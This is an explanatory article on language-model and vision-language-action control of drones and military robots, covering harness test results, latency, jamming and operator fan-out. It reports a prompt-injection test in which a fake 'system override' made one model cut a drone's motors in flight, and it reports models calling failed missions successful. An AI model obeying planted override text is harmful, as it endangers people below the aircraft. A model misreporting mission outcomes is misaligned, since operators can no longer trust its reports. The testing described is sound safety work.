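In one current design, a language model flies a drone by choosing from a fixed list of functions. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that offers 98 such functions. The server presents them to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools, and sends the resulting commands to the drone in MAVLink. It works with any model whose software supports MCP and any drone that runs PX4 or ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots.

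A program on the operator's side sends the model the request and descriptions of all 98 functions, about 22,000 tokens (word fragments) of text. The model returns the name of a function and its values, such as a location and an altitude. The program forwards that call to the server, which checks it and sends the command, so the model never contacts the drone itself. The result goes back to the model, which selects the next function, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the mission is finished.

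Some functions exist only because of how language models behave. Ramos Silva and Burke write that without an explicit function for waiting and monitoring, a model will order a take-off and then immediately order a flight to a waypoint, and the drone will fly into the ground before it has gained height.

They tested eleven model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on ten missions. In most flights, real autopilot software flew a simulated aircraft. The prompts were short and plain, such as a request to fly a square with 60-metre sides and check each corner before moving on. Each model tried each of the eight core missions five times on each autopilot, and they used telemetry, not the model's own claims, to judge whether it had passed.

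On the six ordinary missions, the models succeeded in 76 to 100 percent of attempts with ArduPilot and 60 to 100 percent with PX4. One of the six only changes a setting, so these rates don't measure flying alone. Most models handled take-off, waypoints and returning home nearly every time. They had more trouble uploading a whole mission plan, especially to PX4, where in some trials the aircraft climbed but never flew away from its launch point. In a separate mission, models had to look up the nearest hospital through Google's map service, fly there and come back. They succeeded in 37 of 51 attempts.

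The models did worse on long flights, passing only three of nine trials in which they had to supervise a survey lasting more than ten minutes. When the server kept track of the mission and a fixed script started it, a survey of almost 38 minutes finished even though the controlling program was gone for four of those minutes. The autopilot already had the waypoints, so it could continue without further instructions.

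The server treats the model's commands as untrusted. It checks each one against limits on altitude, speed and area, and rejects any that fall outside them. In 110 trials, a prompt asked for a flight to a point 50 kilometres away. The models declined in 48 trials, the server blocked the command in the other 62, and no aircraft left the permitted zone. The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, compared with 0.6 to 3 seconds for a typical model's decision.

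A second safeguard was much less effective. When the model sends a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors in flight, the server replies with a warning and a code, and the model must repeat the command with that code. This stops accidental commands and invented codes, but a tricked model can copy the real code from the reply. One mission contained a fake "system override" that told the model to do this. Among the eleven configurations, Grok 4.20 with reasoning off cut the motors in all ten of its trials, while the same model with reasoning on refused every time. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the second confirmation should travel over a channel the model can't write to, which they have not built.

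They also flew real quadcopters in netted cages, with a safety pilot holding a radio override. Models from five companies each had to roll an imaginary die, fly one metre in the direction it gave, and land. All five succeeded on both an ArduPilot and a PX4 aircraft, though the ten successes took twenty attempts. These flights show that the commands work on real hardware, but flying one metre under a three-metre ceiling is much simpler than searching a valley.

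The simulated results are more informative because there are 863 for the main group of models. But Ramos Silva and Burke built the server, wrote the attacks on it and scored the flights themselves. They also relaxed some of the scoring rules after the flights. For example, counting a drone as arrived at 20 metres from its target instead of 15 reduced the overall failure rate from 12.2 to 11.9 percent. They disclose all this. They report no measured comparison with anyone else's system.

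### A model that produces the movements itself

The other design uses a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out movements. In the notation for policies, the instruction ℓ becomes an extra input, and the output is usually a short run of actions rather than one:

(a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+k}) = π(o_t, ℓ)

Developers typically start with a model that can already describe pictures. They train it on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, so it learns which movements go with which images and instructions.

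Helix, which the American robot maker Figure presented in 2025, is a well-known example. Figure says a network with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) processes the images and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passes a list of numbers to a much smaller network of 80 million parameters, which sets targets for the robot's arms, hands, head and torso 200 times a second. Even here, the AI doesn't run the lowest layer, where controllers at the joints turn those targets into current.

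A vision-language-action model can react to what the camera shows while the robot is moving, which makes it useful for picking up a cup that somebody has just nudged. The models in the drone tests received position, attitude, velocity and the state of the aircraft but no camera images, so a drone of that kind would need a separate recognition program to find a red vehicle.

The disadvantage is that the network replaces the separate layers between the instruction and the movement. A server can compare a waypoint's coordinates with a boundary and reject one that is 50 kilometres away. If a network only outputs commands like "lean a little further left", no single command is obviously wrong, so the flight software has to stop the drone when it reaches the boundary. For a drone over a valley, the function list seems safer for navigation, with a vision model to examine the pictures.

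### Scout AI's demonstration and the Orchestrator challenge

In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a closed test of Scout AI's Fury system in central California. Someone typed a command into the system, and a model of more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission. It delegated the work to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and several drones, and those models gave commands to the driving and flight software. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them found a truck and blew it up.

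Jacobs writes that no human intervened in real time. Scout AI says in a press release, probably about the same event, that Fury submits its plan to the commander for approval before acting. Both accounts can be true if a person approved the plan and then let Fury carry it out.

The evidence comes almost entirely from Scout AI. Jacobs relies on a report in Wired and names no outside witness, while New Atlas gives the company as its source. OODA Loop quotes a TechCrunch reporter whom Scout AI invited to its training operations at a military base, but visiting a training site does not verify a strike.

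Even if everything happened as described, it was one success, with no published count of failed attempts. The target was an unarmed truck set out for the test, so the result doesn't show whether Fury could pick the right truck out of five, cope with jamming, or notice that an order was a mistake. It also doesn't show that the mission needed such a large model. In the drone tests by Ramos Silva and Burke, a fixed script with no AI passed all eight missions it could run. A fair test of Fury would change something halfway through, such as the truck's position, and compare the result with a script's. Scout AI expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready for use.

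New Atlas calls Fury a vision-language-action model but reports that it keeps each machine's existing flight controls and stabilising code. Fury therefore connects to those controls much like the function-calling design does, whatever its models do internally. Fury's developer also claims that it can read an unfamiliar robot's technical documents and work out how to command it. This would save a lot of engineering but add another step where a misunderstanding could occur.

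In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million competition, the Orchestrator challenge, for software of this kind, which would turn a commander's orders into instructions for groups of drones. OpenAI's role was reportedly to translate speech into those instructions. That is a narrow job in the top layer and involves no steering, but every layer below relies on the translation. If the translation of "hold fire until they cross the river" leaves out the condition, even flight software that works correctly will carry out the wrong order.

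### Where "find the red vehicle and report" can change its meaning

The wording of the order is itself ambiguous. "The" red vehicle suggests that the commander has a particular one in mind, perhaps a lorry somebody saw that morning, but the model receives only the words. "Report" could mean to report at once or after searching the whole valley. A person would probably ask, and a language model can also send a question back if its designers gave it a way to do so and it detects the ambiguity.

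The plan then determines which area the drone searches. If the plan covers only the valley floor and the red lorry is parked on the ridge, the drone will accurately report no red vehicle in the area it searched, even though there is one in the area the commander meant.

At the task layer, "red vehicle" means whatever the recognition program accepts. The program typically scores each object in the picture and reports those above a threshold. A red tractor might pass and a muddy red lorry might not. If the task ends at the first match, an order to find a particular vehicle has become an order to find any object that scores high enough.

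Even a simple waypoint can go wrong if its altitude is measured from the wrong reference level, called the altitude frame. If the launch point is 300 metres above sea level, 60 metres above the launch point is a sensible height, but 60 metres above sea level is 240 metres underground. Ramos Silva and Burke found this sort of mistake five times in their own code. In one case the zero point had moved, because the autopilot resets it to wherever the aircraft was last armed.

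The reply to a waypoint command can also mislead. "Success" from the server meant that the autopilot had accepted the command, not that the drone had arrived. The largest group of failures was 20 trials in which models sent the next command without checking that the drone had arrived. Every time, they told the operator that the mission had gone well. If this happened in the valley, the drone would photograph the wrong strip and the model would report it empty.

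Durations are similarly unreliable, because a language model has no clock. When the prompt asked for a hover of about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 simulated flights came within two seconds. The typical hover ranged from 1.9 seconds with one model to 18.1 with another. The models let time pass by requesting more readings, so the drone hovered longer when the model was slower. If the drone has to watch a parked vehicle for a minute to see whether anyone gets in, ordinary code should time the minute.

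Below the waypoint, the order no longer contains anything about vehicles or reports, so the remaining errors are mostly in execution. A faulty sensor can still make a reading differ from the real value. On one of the real quadcopters, nearby electronics heated the barometer, which measures height from air pressure. Air from the propellers cooled it at take-off, the autopilot registered this as a climb, and the aircraft descended to correct it while every display showed a steady altitude. If the model had reported the aircraft's height, its report would have matched the instruments but been wrong.

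The report has to travel back up through the same layers, and the tests raise the most concern about this step. Of 123 failed trials, the models reported 62 as successes. In 30 of those, they were repeating a false message from the server, so the error was not only theirs. In one closing message, a model reported that the mission was complete but also gave its true position, 1,209 metres from the launch point it should have returned to.

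Ramos Silva and Burke want the program that tracks the mission to report its progress, instead of leaving the model to infer it. For the red vehicle, the drone could also send back the photograph, the time, the coordinates and a map of the strips it flew. The commander could then see if the "vehicle" is a tractor, or if the drone has not searched the ridge.

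## How delay, bandwidth and jamming limit control from afar

A drone can send its commander a photograph only while the link works, and the commander's answer takes time to come back. A delay of a few seconds makes no difference if the photograph shows a parked lorry, but it matters if a driverless car has a deer in front of it. A cleverer decision-maker at the far end of the link can't recover the lost time.

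### Adding up the delay

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, at a height of 35,786 kilometres. A radio signal travels at 299,792 kilometres a second and has to go up and come down again, so one hop takes at least

2 × 35,786 / 299,792 = 0.24 seconds

A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite takes about 0.24 seconds to travel between two stations directly beneath the satellite, and nearly 0.28 seconds between stations near the edge of its view. An offboard decision-maker uses the link twice in each loop, once to receive sensor data and once to send a command. Even the shorter delay therefore adds about 0.48 seconds to each loop, not counting the time taken to decide.

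The language models that Ramos Silva and Burke tested on drones took 0.6 to 3 seconds for a typical decision. The table adds up these times for a car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour). It leaves out the camera, video compression and network equipment, which all add further delay.

| Decision-maker | Link, both ways | Model | Distance covered meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model in the car | None | 0.6 s | 12 m |
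| Instant decision beyond the satellite | 0.48 s | None | 9.6 m |
| Fast model beyond the satellite | 0.48 s | 0.6 s | 21.6 m |
| Slow model beyond the satellite | 0.48 s | 3 s | 69.6 m |

Suppose the deer steps out 40 metres ahead. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. That leaves 11 metres, which the car covers in 0.57 seconds. The satellite link takes up 0.48 seconds of that, and a model that takes 0.6 seconds would just miss the deadline even on a computer inside the car. Braking for a deer therefore requires a fast, simple program on the vehicle, however close the language model is.

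The link delay is often the easier part to reduce. A satellite 550 kilometres overhead adds less than 4 milliseconds per hop, and a radio signal crosses ten kilometres of front line in about 33 microseconds. Yet CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the difficulties facing Ukrainian pilots of first-person-view drones. Almost all of that delay must come from the equipment. It seems unlikely that anyone could fly manually with so much delay throughout, so the figure probably describes the worst parts of a flight. With a three-second delay, a vehicle fleeing at 20 metres a second is 60 metres from where the pilot sees it.

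### When a late correction makes things worse

Delay can also make a machine unstable. Suppose a drone swings back and forth past its hover point, and a distant computer tries to steady it by pushing against each swing. If the push arrives half a cycle late, it acts in the same direction as the swing and makes it bigger.

Engineers measure this lateness as an angle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. The crossover frequency, ω_c, is the frequency at which the loop returns a disturbance at exactly its original size. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can take at that frequency before its corrections start to feed the swing. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ω_c × τ radians, so the longest delay the loop can take is

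delay margin = phase margin / ω_c

with the phase margin in radians. *Delay and delay margin*, a page of online course notes, derives the formula in this way.

Suppose a computer at the far end of the satellite link takes over the autopilot's position controller, which requests a velocity v* = k(p* − p), and the drone reaches that velocity almost at once. This loop has a crossover frequency of k and a phase margin of 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians. With k at 0.5 per second, the delay margin is 1.57 / 0.5 = 3.1 seconds, so a round trip of 0.48 seconds does little harm.

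An engineer who wants the drone to hold its place in gusts might raise k to 5. The delay margin then falls to 0.31 seconds, and the satellite link's delay makes the loop unstable. The drone overshoots, each correction arrives after the drone has turned back, and its swings grow. *Delay and delay margin* gives a similar example, in which a tenfold increase in gain cuts the margin from 3.49 seconds to 0.296.

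If the distant computer sends the waypoint p* and leaves the rest to the autopilot, the problem disappears, even with k at 5. The autopilot measures the drone's position on board, so the satellite delay is no longer inside the control loop. A new waypoint still takes effect 0.24 seconds late, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels about 5 metres in that time.

Delay from a slow model is as harmful as delay from a long link. If the model takes three seconds to choose each velocity and operates over the satellite link, the total delay is 3.48 seconds, which is too long even for the gentle controller.

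Most loops have less margin than this one. As a rule of thumb, a loop should stay stable with up to 45 degrees of extra phase lag, according to the University of Illinois' *Lecture 16C*. A loop with exactly that margin can tolerate the satellite's 0.48-second delay only if its crossover frequency is below 1.6 radians a second, or about one cycle every four seconds. A quadcopter has to correct its balance far faster than that.

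Whether a controller can cope with a delay depends partly on how the machine behaves without correction. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2019), in *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay*, note that a stable system has no maximum delay, since a controller that does nothing leaves it stable. For an unstable system whose error grows like e^(λt), a linear controller with fixed settings can't tolerate more than 2π/λ seconds of delay, and the true limit may be much lower. Other kinds of controller can in theory handle any delay their designer plans for.

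That theory is not much help against a sudden knock, because a controller can allow for a known delay by predicting the machine's motion, but it can't predict the knock. In *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019) balanced an 18-centimetre plywood pendulum upright with two small propellers. Its λ is 7.3 per second. If a knock leaves it leaning by one degree, it will lean by about 17 degrees after 0.48 seconds, before a controller on the far side of the satellite link has had any effect.

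### How few bits will do

Keeping the pendulum upright takes very little information, provided that it arrives promptly. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum. For a system with one variable, the error changes from one step to the next as

X_{n+1} = aX_n + Z_n − U_n

where X_n is the error at step n, a is the factor by which it grows if nobody intervenes, Z_n is a random disturbance, and U_n is the correction. At each step the sensor can send the controller one of M different messages. The smallest M that can keep the error under control is

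M = ⌊a⌋ + 1

where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down to a whole number. In bits, that is log₂ M per step. Mathematicians already knew that fewer messages could not work. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that this number is enough even when the disturbance occasionally takes very large values.

If a = 1.5, the disturbance is at most 1, and the error is known to lie between −8 and 8, the formula gives two messages, or one bit. The sensor therefore reports only the error's sign. A positive error lies between 0 and 8 and grows to between 0 and 12 by the next step. The controller subtracts 6, which leaves a range of −6 to 6, and the disturbance widens this to −7 to 7. After another step the range is −6.25 to 6.25, and it keeps shrinking towards −4 to 4.

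With a = 3, one bit is no longer enough. The range of 0 to 8 grows to 0 to 24, the best correction shifts it to −12 to 12, and the disturbance widens it to −13 to 13. The controller's uncertainty therefore grows despite each message. Two bits, which allow four possible messages, bring the range down again.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the minimum data rate for a system with several variables and no disturbances. It is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors, counting only the directions in which the error grows. The pendulum's error doubles 10.56 times a second, so the minimum is 10.56 bits a second.

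In experiments by Khojasteh and colleagues, 8.66 bits a second of message content was enough. The theorem still holds, because the sensor transmitted only when the controller's estimate had drifted too far, so the timing of each message also carried information. This method depends on a short delay. When messages could take up to 6 milliseconds to arrive, one bit in each was enough. At up to 15 milliseconds, each message needed seven bits, because the controller could no longer tell much from the arrival time about when the message was sent.

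A modest video stream of one megabit a second carries about 95,000 times as much data as the pendulum needs. The theorem assumes that the sensor measures the error directly, so only that number has to be sent. A drone looking for a red vehicle has no number to send until a program has found the vehicle in the picture. If the link is too narrow for video, that program has to run onboard, even if the decision about what to do next is still made on the ground.

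### A slow supervisor above a fast loop

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey from September, apply this engineering to language models. They treat the model as a second unreliable network. Its computing time acts as a delay, a failed call acts as a lost packet, and an invented answer acts as a disturbance. In slightly simplified notation, their control law is

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(t_k)) for t_k ≤ t < t_{k+1}

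Here x is the state of the machine, κ is the fast controller, and θ is whatever the model last chose, such as a waypoint, a speed limit or a mode. The fast controller reads x continuously, while θ stays fixed until the model's next answer at t_{k+1}. If a call fails, the old θ remains in force.

If a model takes τ seconds to compute an order, the data behind that order is already τ seconds old when the order takes effect. The next order arrives at least τ seconds later, so just before it arrives, the machine is acting on data at least 2τ seconds old. If τ is three seconds, the data is then at least six seconds old, and a machine moving at 20 metres a second has travelled at least 120 metres since the data was collected.

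Du and Chan say supervisory models operate on a scale of seconds to minutes. Google's RT-2, a vision-language-action model, works in less than a second. Du and Chan rule out language models for feedback in milliseconds. These are broad classes, so the times from the drone tests are a better guide for a delay budget. A greenhouse is one of the few places where a language model can reasonably act as the controller, because the temperature changes slowly enough for the model to keep up.

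Du and Chan also offer a rule for keeping such a system safe. The whole system should remain stable if the fast loop stays stable when its settings are somewhat wrong and the model's errors stay within a known bound. They call this a template rather than a theorem because nobody has a general bound on a language model's errors, whereas the delay in an order can be measured.

### What a jammer does to the link

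A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the link uses. According to CSIS, Russia uses portable sets to protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and large installations with their own generators to disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also often interfere with Ukrainian drones in the same airspace.

A jammer can block control of drones near it because a radio signal's power falls with the square of distance. Suppose a drone is 5 kilometres from its pilot and 250 metres from a jammer that transmits with the same power on the same frequencies. The noise at the drone's receiver is then (5,000 / 250)² = 400 times as strong as the pilot's signal. The drone gets this close in the last seconds of its attack, when the pilot most needs control.

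Even then, some information can get through. Shannon's formula gives the most that a channel of bandwidth B can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. For a channel 10 megahertz wide, the limit is 10 million bits a second when signal and noise are equally strong, and about 36,000 when the noise is 400 times stronger. That is far too little for video but plenty for waypoints. Cheap radios come nowhere near the limit, so in practice they fail much earlier.

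Hills and the curve of the earth can block a radio link even without jamming. Over flat ground, a radio on a 4-metre mast can reach a drone at an altitude of 100 metres from about 49 kilometres away, but a drone at 1 metre from only about 12 kilometres. A pilot can therefore lose the video during the final dive because the drone is too low.

### What the machine does when orders stop

Every remotely operated machine needs a lost-link behaviour, which its owner has to choose before anyone knows why the link will fail.

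| Behaviour | What it needs onboard | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or stop | Balance and a way to hold position | The battery runs down, and the machine is an easy target |
| Land at once | A measurement of height | The owner may lose it, perhaps to the opponent |
| Return to the launch point | A position fix | The task fails, and the machine may lead an observer to its crew |
| Hold course | A heading, speed and height | It hits whatever is in the way |
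| Continue a stored mission | A route and a way to navigate | It acts on old information, and a command to stop can't reach it |

An opponent who knows what a drone does when it loses its link can exploit that behavior. If the drone lands, the opponent can jam the link and capture it. A drone set to return home is unlikely to get there if the same jammer blocks satellite navigation and the drone has no other way to find its position.

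The VGI-9, which CSIS calls one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine, can hold a drone on course through jamming. The pilot's screen shows the signal-to-noise ratio. When jamming starts to overwhelm the signal, the pilot levels the drone and switches on a cruise mode that keeps its height, speed and direction fixed until it leaves the jammed area. At 20 metres a second, a drone takes 30 seconds to cross a jammed area 600 metres wide, and a heading error of 5 degrees would put it about 50 metres off course by the time it got across.

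Long-range attack drones have to fly without orders for much longer, because the band of Russian jamming along the border is 60 kilometres wide and takes 24 minutes to cross at 150 kilometres an hour. According to CSIS, these drones usually follow a stored route of more than 1,000 waypoints, and some find their position by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. People choose the target and every turn of the route in advance, so the drone itself decides very little.

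### A cable in place of the radio

Some attack drones in Ukraine unwind a thin glass fibre as they fly, which carries commands from the pilot and video back. Radio jamming doesn't affect this link, and the drone sends out no radio signal for a detector to find. The video stays clear when the drone flies behind a hill and all the way down to the target. Light takes about 50 microseconds to travel through ten kilometres of fibre, so the cable adds almost no delay.

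The length of the fibre limits the range, and the spool's weight leaves less capacity for the battery or the explosive. The fibre can snag on a tree or snap under a passing vehicle. Fibre suits a single drone on a fairly direct course much better than a dozen circling over the same village.

The fibre also lets an AI decision-maker run on a large computer in a shelter, which can receive the drone's video and steer the drone continuously without a processor on board. A direct extension can therefore keep working under jamming as long as its cable is intact. If the cable breaks, the drone falls back on its lost-link behaviour like any other.

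### Terminal guidance and the Ukrainian hit rates

Terminal guidance requires the link only until the pilot has chosen a target. In the system made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a vehicle in the video and flips a switch. A red square then appears around the vehicle, and the onboard program takes control. One algorithm tracks the vehicle from frame to frame and another flies the drone towards it, while a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline. With the VGI-9, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak spot if the link is working.

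A drone that flies itself to the target after locking on can defeat jamming only if it locks on outside the jammer's range. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* gives the distance that drones can fly by themselves as 100 to 1,000 metres. If a working jammer has a radius of 200 to 300 metres, a drone that locks on at a kilometre is well outside it, but one that locks on at 100 metres does so too late, unless the pilot's signal has survived that far in.

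CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These claims are consistent, because if each drone succeeds with probability p, a unit needs 1/p drones on average, which is 8.3 at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent.

Like CSIS's ranges for target recognition, these figures come from interviews and carry the same risk of bias. CSIS writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but people who work together may agree only because they have all heard the same number. Nobody ran a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the module, and CSIS doesn't say how many flights the figures are based on.

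The module's benefit also depends on the pilot's skill. Frontline operators told CSIS that most small-drone missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Compared with those pilots, the module would improve results by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, less than the three to four in CSIS's summary. Much of the benefit may come from making an average pilot as good as an excellent one, which has little to do with jamming.

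It is also unclear which flights the 70 to 80 percent covers. A strike succeeds only if the drone gets close enough to lock on and then hits:

P(success) = P(lock) × P(hit after lock)

Terminal guidance improves the second factor but doesn't help a drone that crashes or loses its link on the way. If a third of the drones never lock on, the overall hit rate can't exceed 67 percent, even with perfect guidance. The high figure may describe only drones that locked on, while the low one describes all launches. A "hit" means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, which might damage a tank without destroying it.

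The improvement could still be real, since a small computer can easily keep a lorry in view for ten seconds when a tired person with a failing video feed would struggle to. But the size of the improvement is much less certain than you might assume from how often the figures are quoted. The Decoder was still repeating them in 2026 with no new evidence.

Press coverage has also inflated the figures. Breaking Defense (2025) reports an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5 percent. It calculates that this would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But making half of a fleet three or four times as effective makes the whole fleet only 2 to 2.5 times as effective. The rest of the increase would have to come from buying several times as many drones.

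### Whether jamming forces decisions onto the platform

Many people in the field take the Ukrainian experience to mean that jamming will push AI decision-making out of the control station and into the machine. The argument runs:

1. A machine that relies on remote decisions needs a working link whenever it needs a decision.
2. An opponent can break the link in the place where the machine has to act.
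3. Some tasks require decisions that nobody can make before the link breaks.
4. Once the link has broken, only software on the platform can make them.
5. Therefore, a machine that has to do such tasks against a jamming opponent needs onboard software that decides.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over how often an opponent can break the link and how many tasks need a late decision.

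Fibre is the clearest counterexample to the claim about breaking the link, at least within the length of a spool. Relays help less. Replacing a pilot five kilometres from the target with a relay drone one kilometre away makes the signal 25 times as strong if the drone transmits at the same power, but a jammer that was 400 times as strong as the signal is still 16 times as strong. Relays can get signals around hills, but CSIS notes that they are not always available or reliable in fast-moving conditions, and the opponent can shoot them down.

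Better radios deserve more attention than they usually get. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine a drone that stayed on fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming made it nearly useless. Its successor can resist jamming, and Skydio has shipped about a thousand drones to Ukraine. Another American aircraft, Shield AI's V-BAT, passed a test against seven powerful jammers at once. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian anti-aircraft battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. The radio link worked, but the mission's success wasn't due to the radio alone, because the aircraft also carried software for navigating without satellites. A V-BAT also costs far more than a first-person-view drone.

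The argument is harder to apply to the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone that reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. CSIS found that people still steer its final approach mainly by hand, and one operator described a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Officials would not explain how the link works. If the link works at that distance, remote control is still possible beyond a 60-kilometre band of jamming.

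One objection is that, although the link will break, little needs deciding afterwards if the orders are narrow enough. A pilot can mark a lorry from a kilometre away, before the drone enters the jammed area. An analyst can choose a refinery a week ahead, because it won't move. In both cases jamming means the machine has to steer itself, but a person still chooses the target.

This seems to be the strongest objection, and it fits how Ukrainian forces use the technology. The drawback is that an order that made sense when the drone was a kilometre away may be wrong by the time it arrives. Someone may have got out of the lorry with their hands up. A program that only tracks the lorry will not detect this, and the pilot can no longer see it.

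Narrower orders also fail against a target that moves within a wide jammed area, such as a missile launcher 40 kilometres behind the front. Nobody can mark it beforehand because its future position is unknown. A fibre of ordinary length won't reach it, and jamming will block a cheap radio's signal. An army can buy a better radio, leave the launcher alone, or send a machine to search the area and attack what it finds. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, is working towards the third option. According to CSIS, its software can load a mission to locate and destroy targets within a set zone and carry it out without communication.

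The argument therefore holds for far fewer tasks than people usually claim. Decisions may move onboard more often because it is cheaper than because it is necessary. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, and a commander equipping thousands of drones may choose it over relays and better radios that would keep a person in control for longer.

The computer that takes over is also small. Du and Chan note that the hardware on vehicles and robots often can't run a large language model, and Ukrainian companies train small models for inexpensive chips. Scout AI's vehicles already carry larger models, so the limit is easing, but a drone built to be destroyed on its first flight will carry the cheapest processor that works. Where jamming forces the choice of target to be made on board, a program that can tell a lorry from a tank will make it, without the larger model that might have identified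 whose lorry it was.

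## One decision-maker with many machines

Much of the interest in AI control comes from the hope that one decision-maker could control many machines, whereas the small program that takes over a strike drone controls only one. Each first-person-view drone in Ukraine needs its own crew, so an army that wants ten times as many in the air needs ten times as many crews unless each crew can handle more drones.

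### The limit on a human operator

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can control at once. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, give a simple formula for it, which they credit to Olsen and Wood:

FO = NT / IT + 1

NT is the neglect time, or how long a machine can go without attention before it performs unacceptably. IT is the interaction time, or how long the operator spends on the machine each time it needs attention. Suppose a supply robot can drive for 60 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 15 seconds. While it drives, the operator has time to help four others, so the fan-out is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5. If software cuts the interaction time to 1.5 seconds, the fan-out rises to 60 / 1.5 + 1 = 41.

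Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide a slightly different quantity, how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, by the interaction time. The two versions agree if the robot keeps working while the operator attends to it, as a car does. A factory robot stands idle during its setup, so its formula has no "+ 1".

In a test of the idea, volunteers each had 18 simulated robots and were offered prizes for finding ten targets in a maze. They kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around nearby ones. In a maze with fewer obstacles, they kept 9.1 of the planning robots moving. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the average from 2.5 to 0.9, so people couldn't keep even one moving all the time. Fan-out therefore depends on the machine, the task and the speed, and a figure from one trial may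 not apply to another.

The formula leaves out the operator's trust in the robots. Olsen and Wood's volunteers often watched a robot that could have managed alone, or redirected it early because they expected a problem. The formula also leaves out whether the task needs more machines. If one robot can reach the target, adding a second doesn't get the task done any sooner.

The most serious omission is waiting. The formula assumes that machines ask for help one at a time and that the operator responds immediately. Nehme and Cummings describe a corrected version:

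FO = NT / (IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

WTQ is the time a machine waits in a queue while the operator helps another, and WTSA is the time before the operator notices that it needs help. In a simulation of several drones, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that including these waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators didn't notice problems. Predicted capacity still fell by 36 percent in a highly automated system that left only exceptions to the operator.

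The correction matters more when software has shortened the interactions. If the operator takes ten seconds to notice each robot, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3.4 in the first example, and from 41 to 6.2 in the example with 1.5-second interactions. Software that only speeds up the typing would not reach even 6.2, since Olsen and Wood found that giving the command was a minor part of the interaction. The operator spends most of the time choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, and working out a solution. A program would have to do all of this to reach 41, which would make it the decision-maker.

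By the same arithmetic, a language model that takes three seconds per decision could serve 21 of these robots, and one that takes 0.6 seconds could serve 101, if their requests never coincided. When requests do coincide, a data centre can run more copies of the model, whereas a person can work on only one difficult problem at a time. The communication link, rather than attention, then limits how many robots the model can serve.

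Current military formations are far from such ratios. The Army Research Laboratory put 13 soldiers in charge of a simulated formation with one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared supply of small drones. The soldiers reported that their workload stayed stable over two weeks as the missions became more complex, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). This suggests that such a team can work, but not that it needs far fewer soldiers.

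### Central, layered and distributed control

Under central control, one program receives every machine's reports and sends every machine its orders. Under layered control, the program at the top gives objectives to a few leaders, which may be machines or other programs, and each leader divides the work among its followers. Under distributed control, the machines exchange messages and divide the work among themselves.

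| Control | What it needs from the link | What happens if the centre is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Central | A link from every machine to the centre, for all reports and orders | Every machine falls back on its lost-link behaviour |
| Layered | A long link to each leader, and short links from leaders to followers | Each group can finish its current objective, but gets no new one |
| Distributed | Short links between neighbours, for small messages | There is no centre to lose, but a commander who loses contact can't change the objective |

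Central control of 40 drones needs 40 long links. Organising the same drones into five leaders with seven followers each takes only five long links and 35 short ones. Short links are also harder to jam. If a jammer and another drone are both 250 metres from a drone and transmit at the same power, the drone receives the jamming as strongly as the signal.

SAGE centralized control within each sector, while Scout AI's Fury uses layers, with a large model assigning work to smaller ones on the vehicles. An F-22 fighter has also sent high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. In a later version of this arrangement, the YFQ-44A could itself direct other machines.

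In June 2026 Shield AI announced a test in Oklahoma in which its V-BAT drone served as a high-flying communications relay between a ground station and faster attack drones called Hornets. When interference blocked the direct signal to the Hornets, the V-BAT passed on new tasks and coordinates. The company says its Hivemind software also changed courses and reassigned targets in flight without a person's help. If so, software in the air made at least some of the decisions, even though the drones could still receive instructions through the relay.

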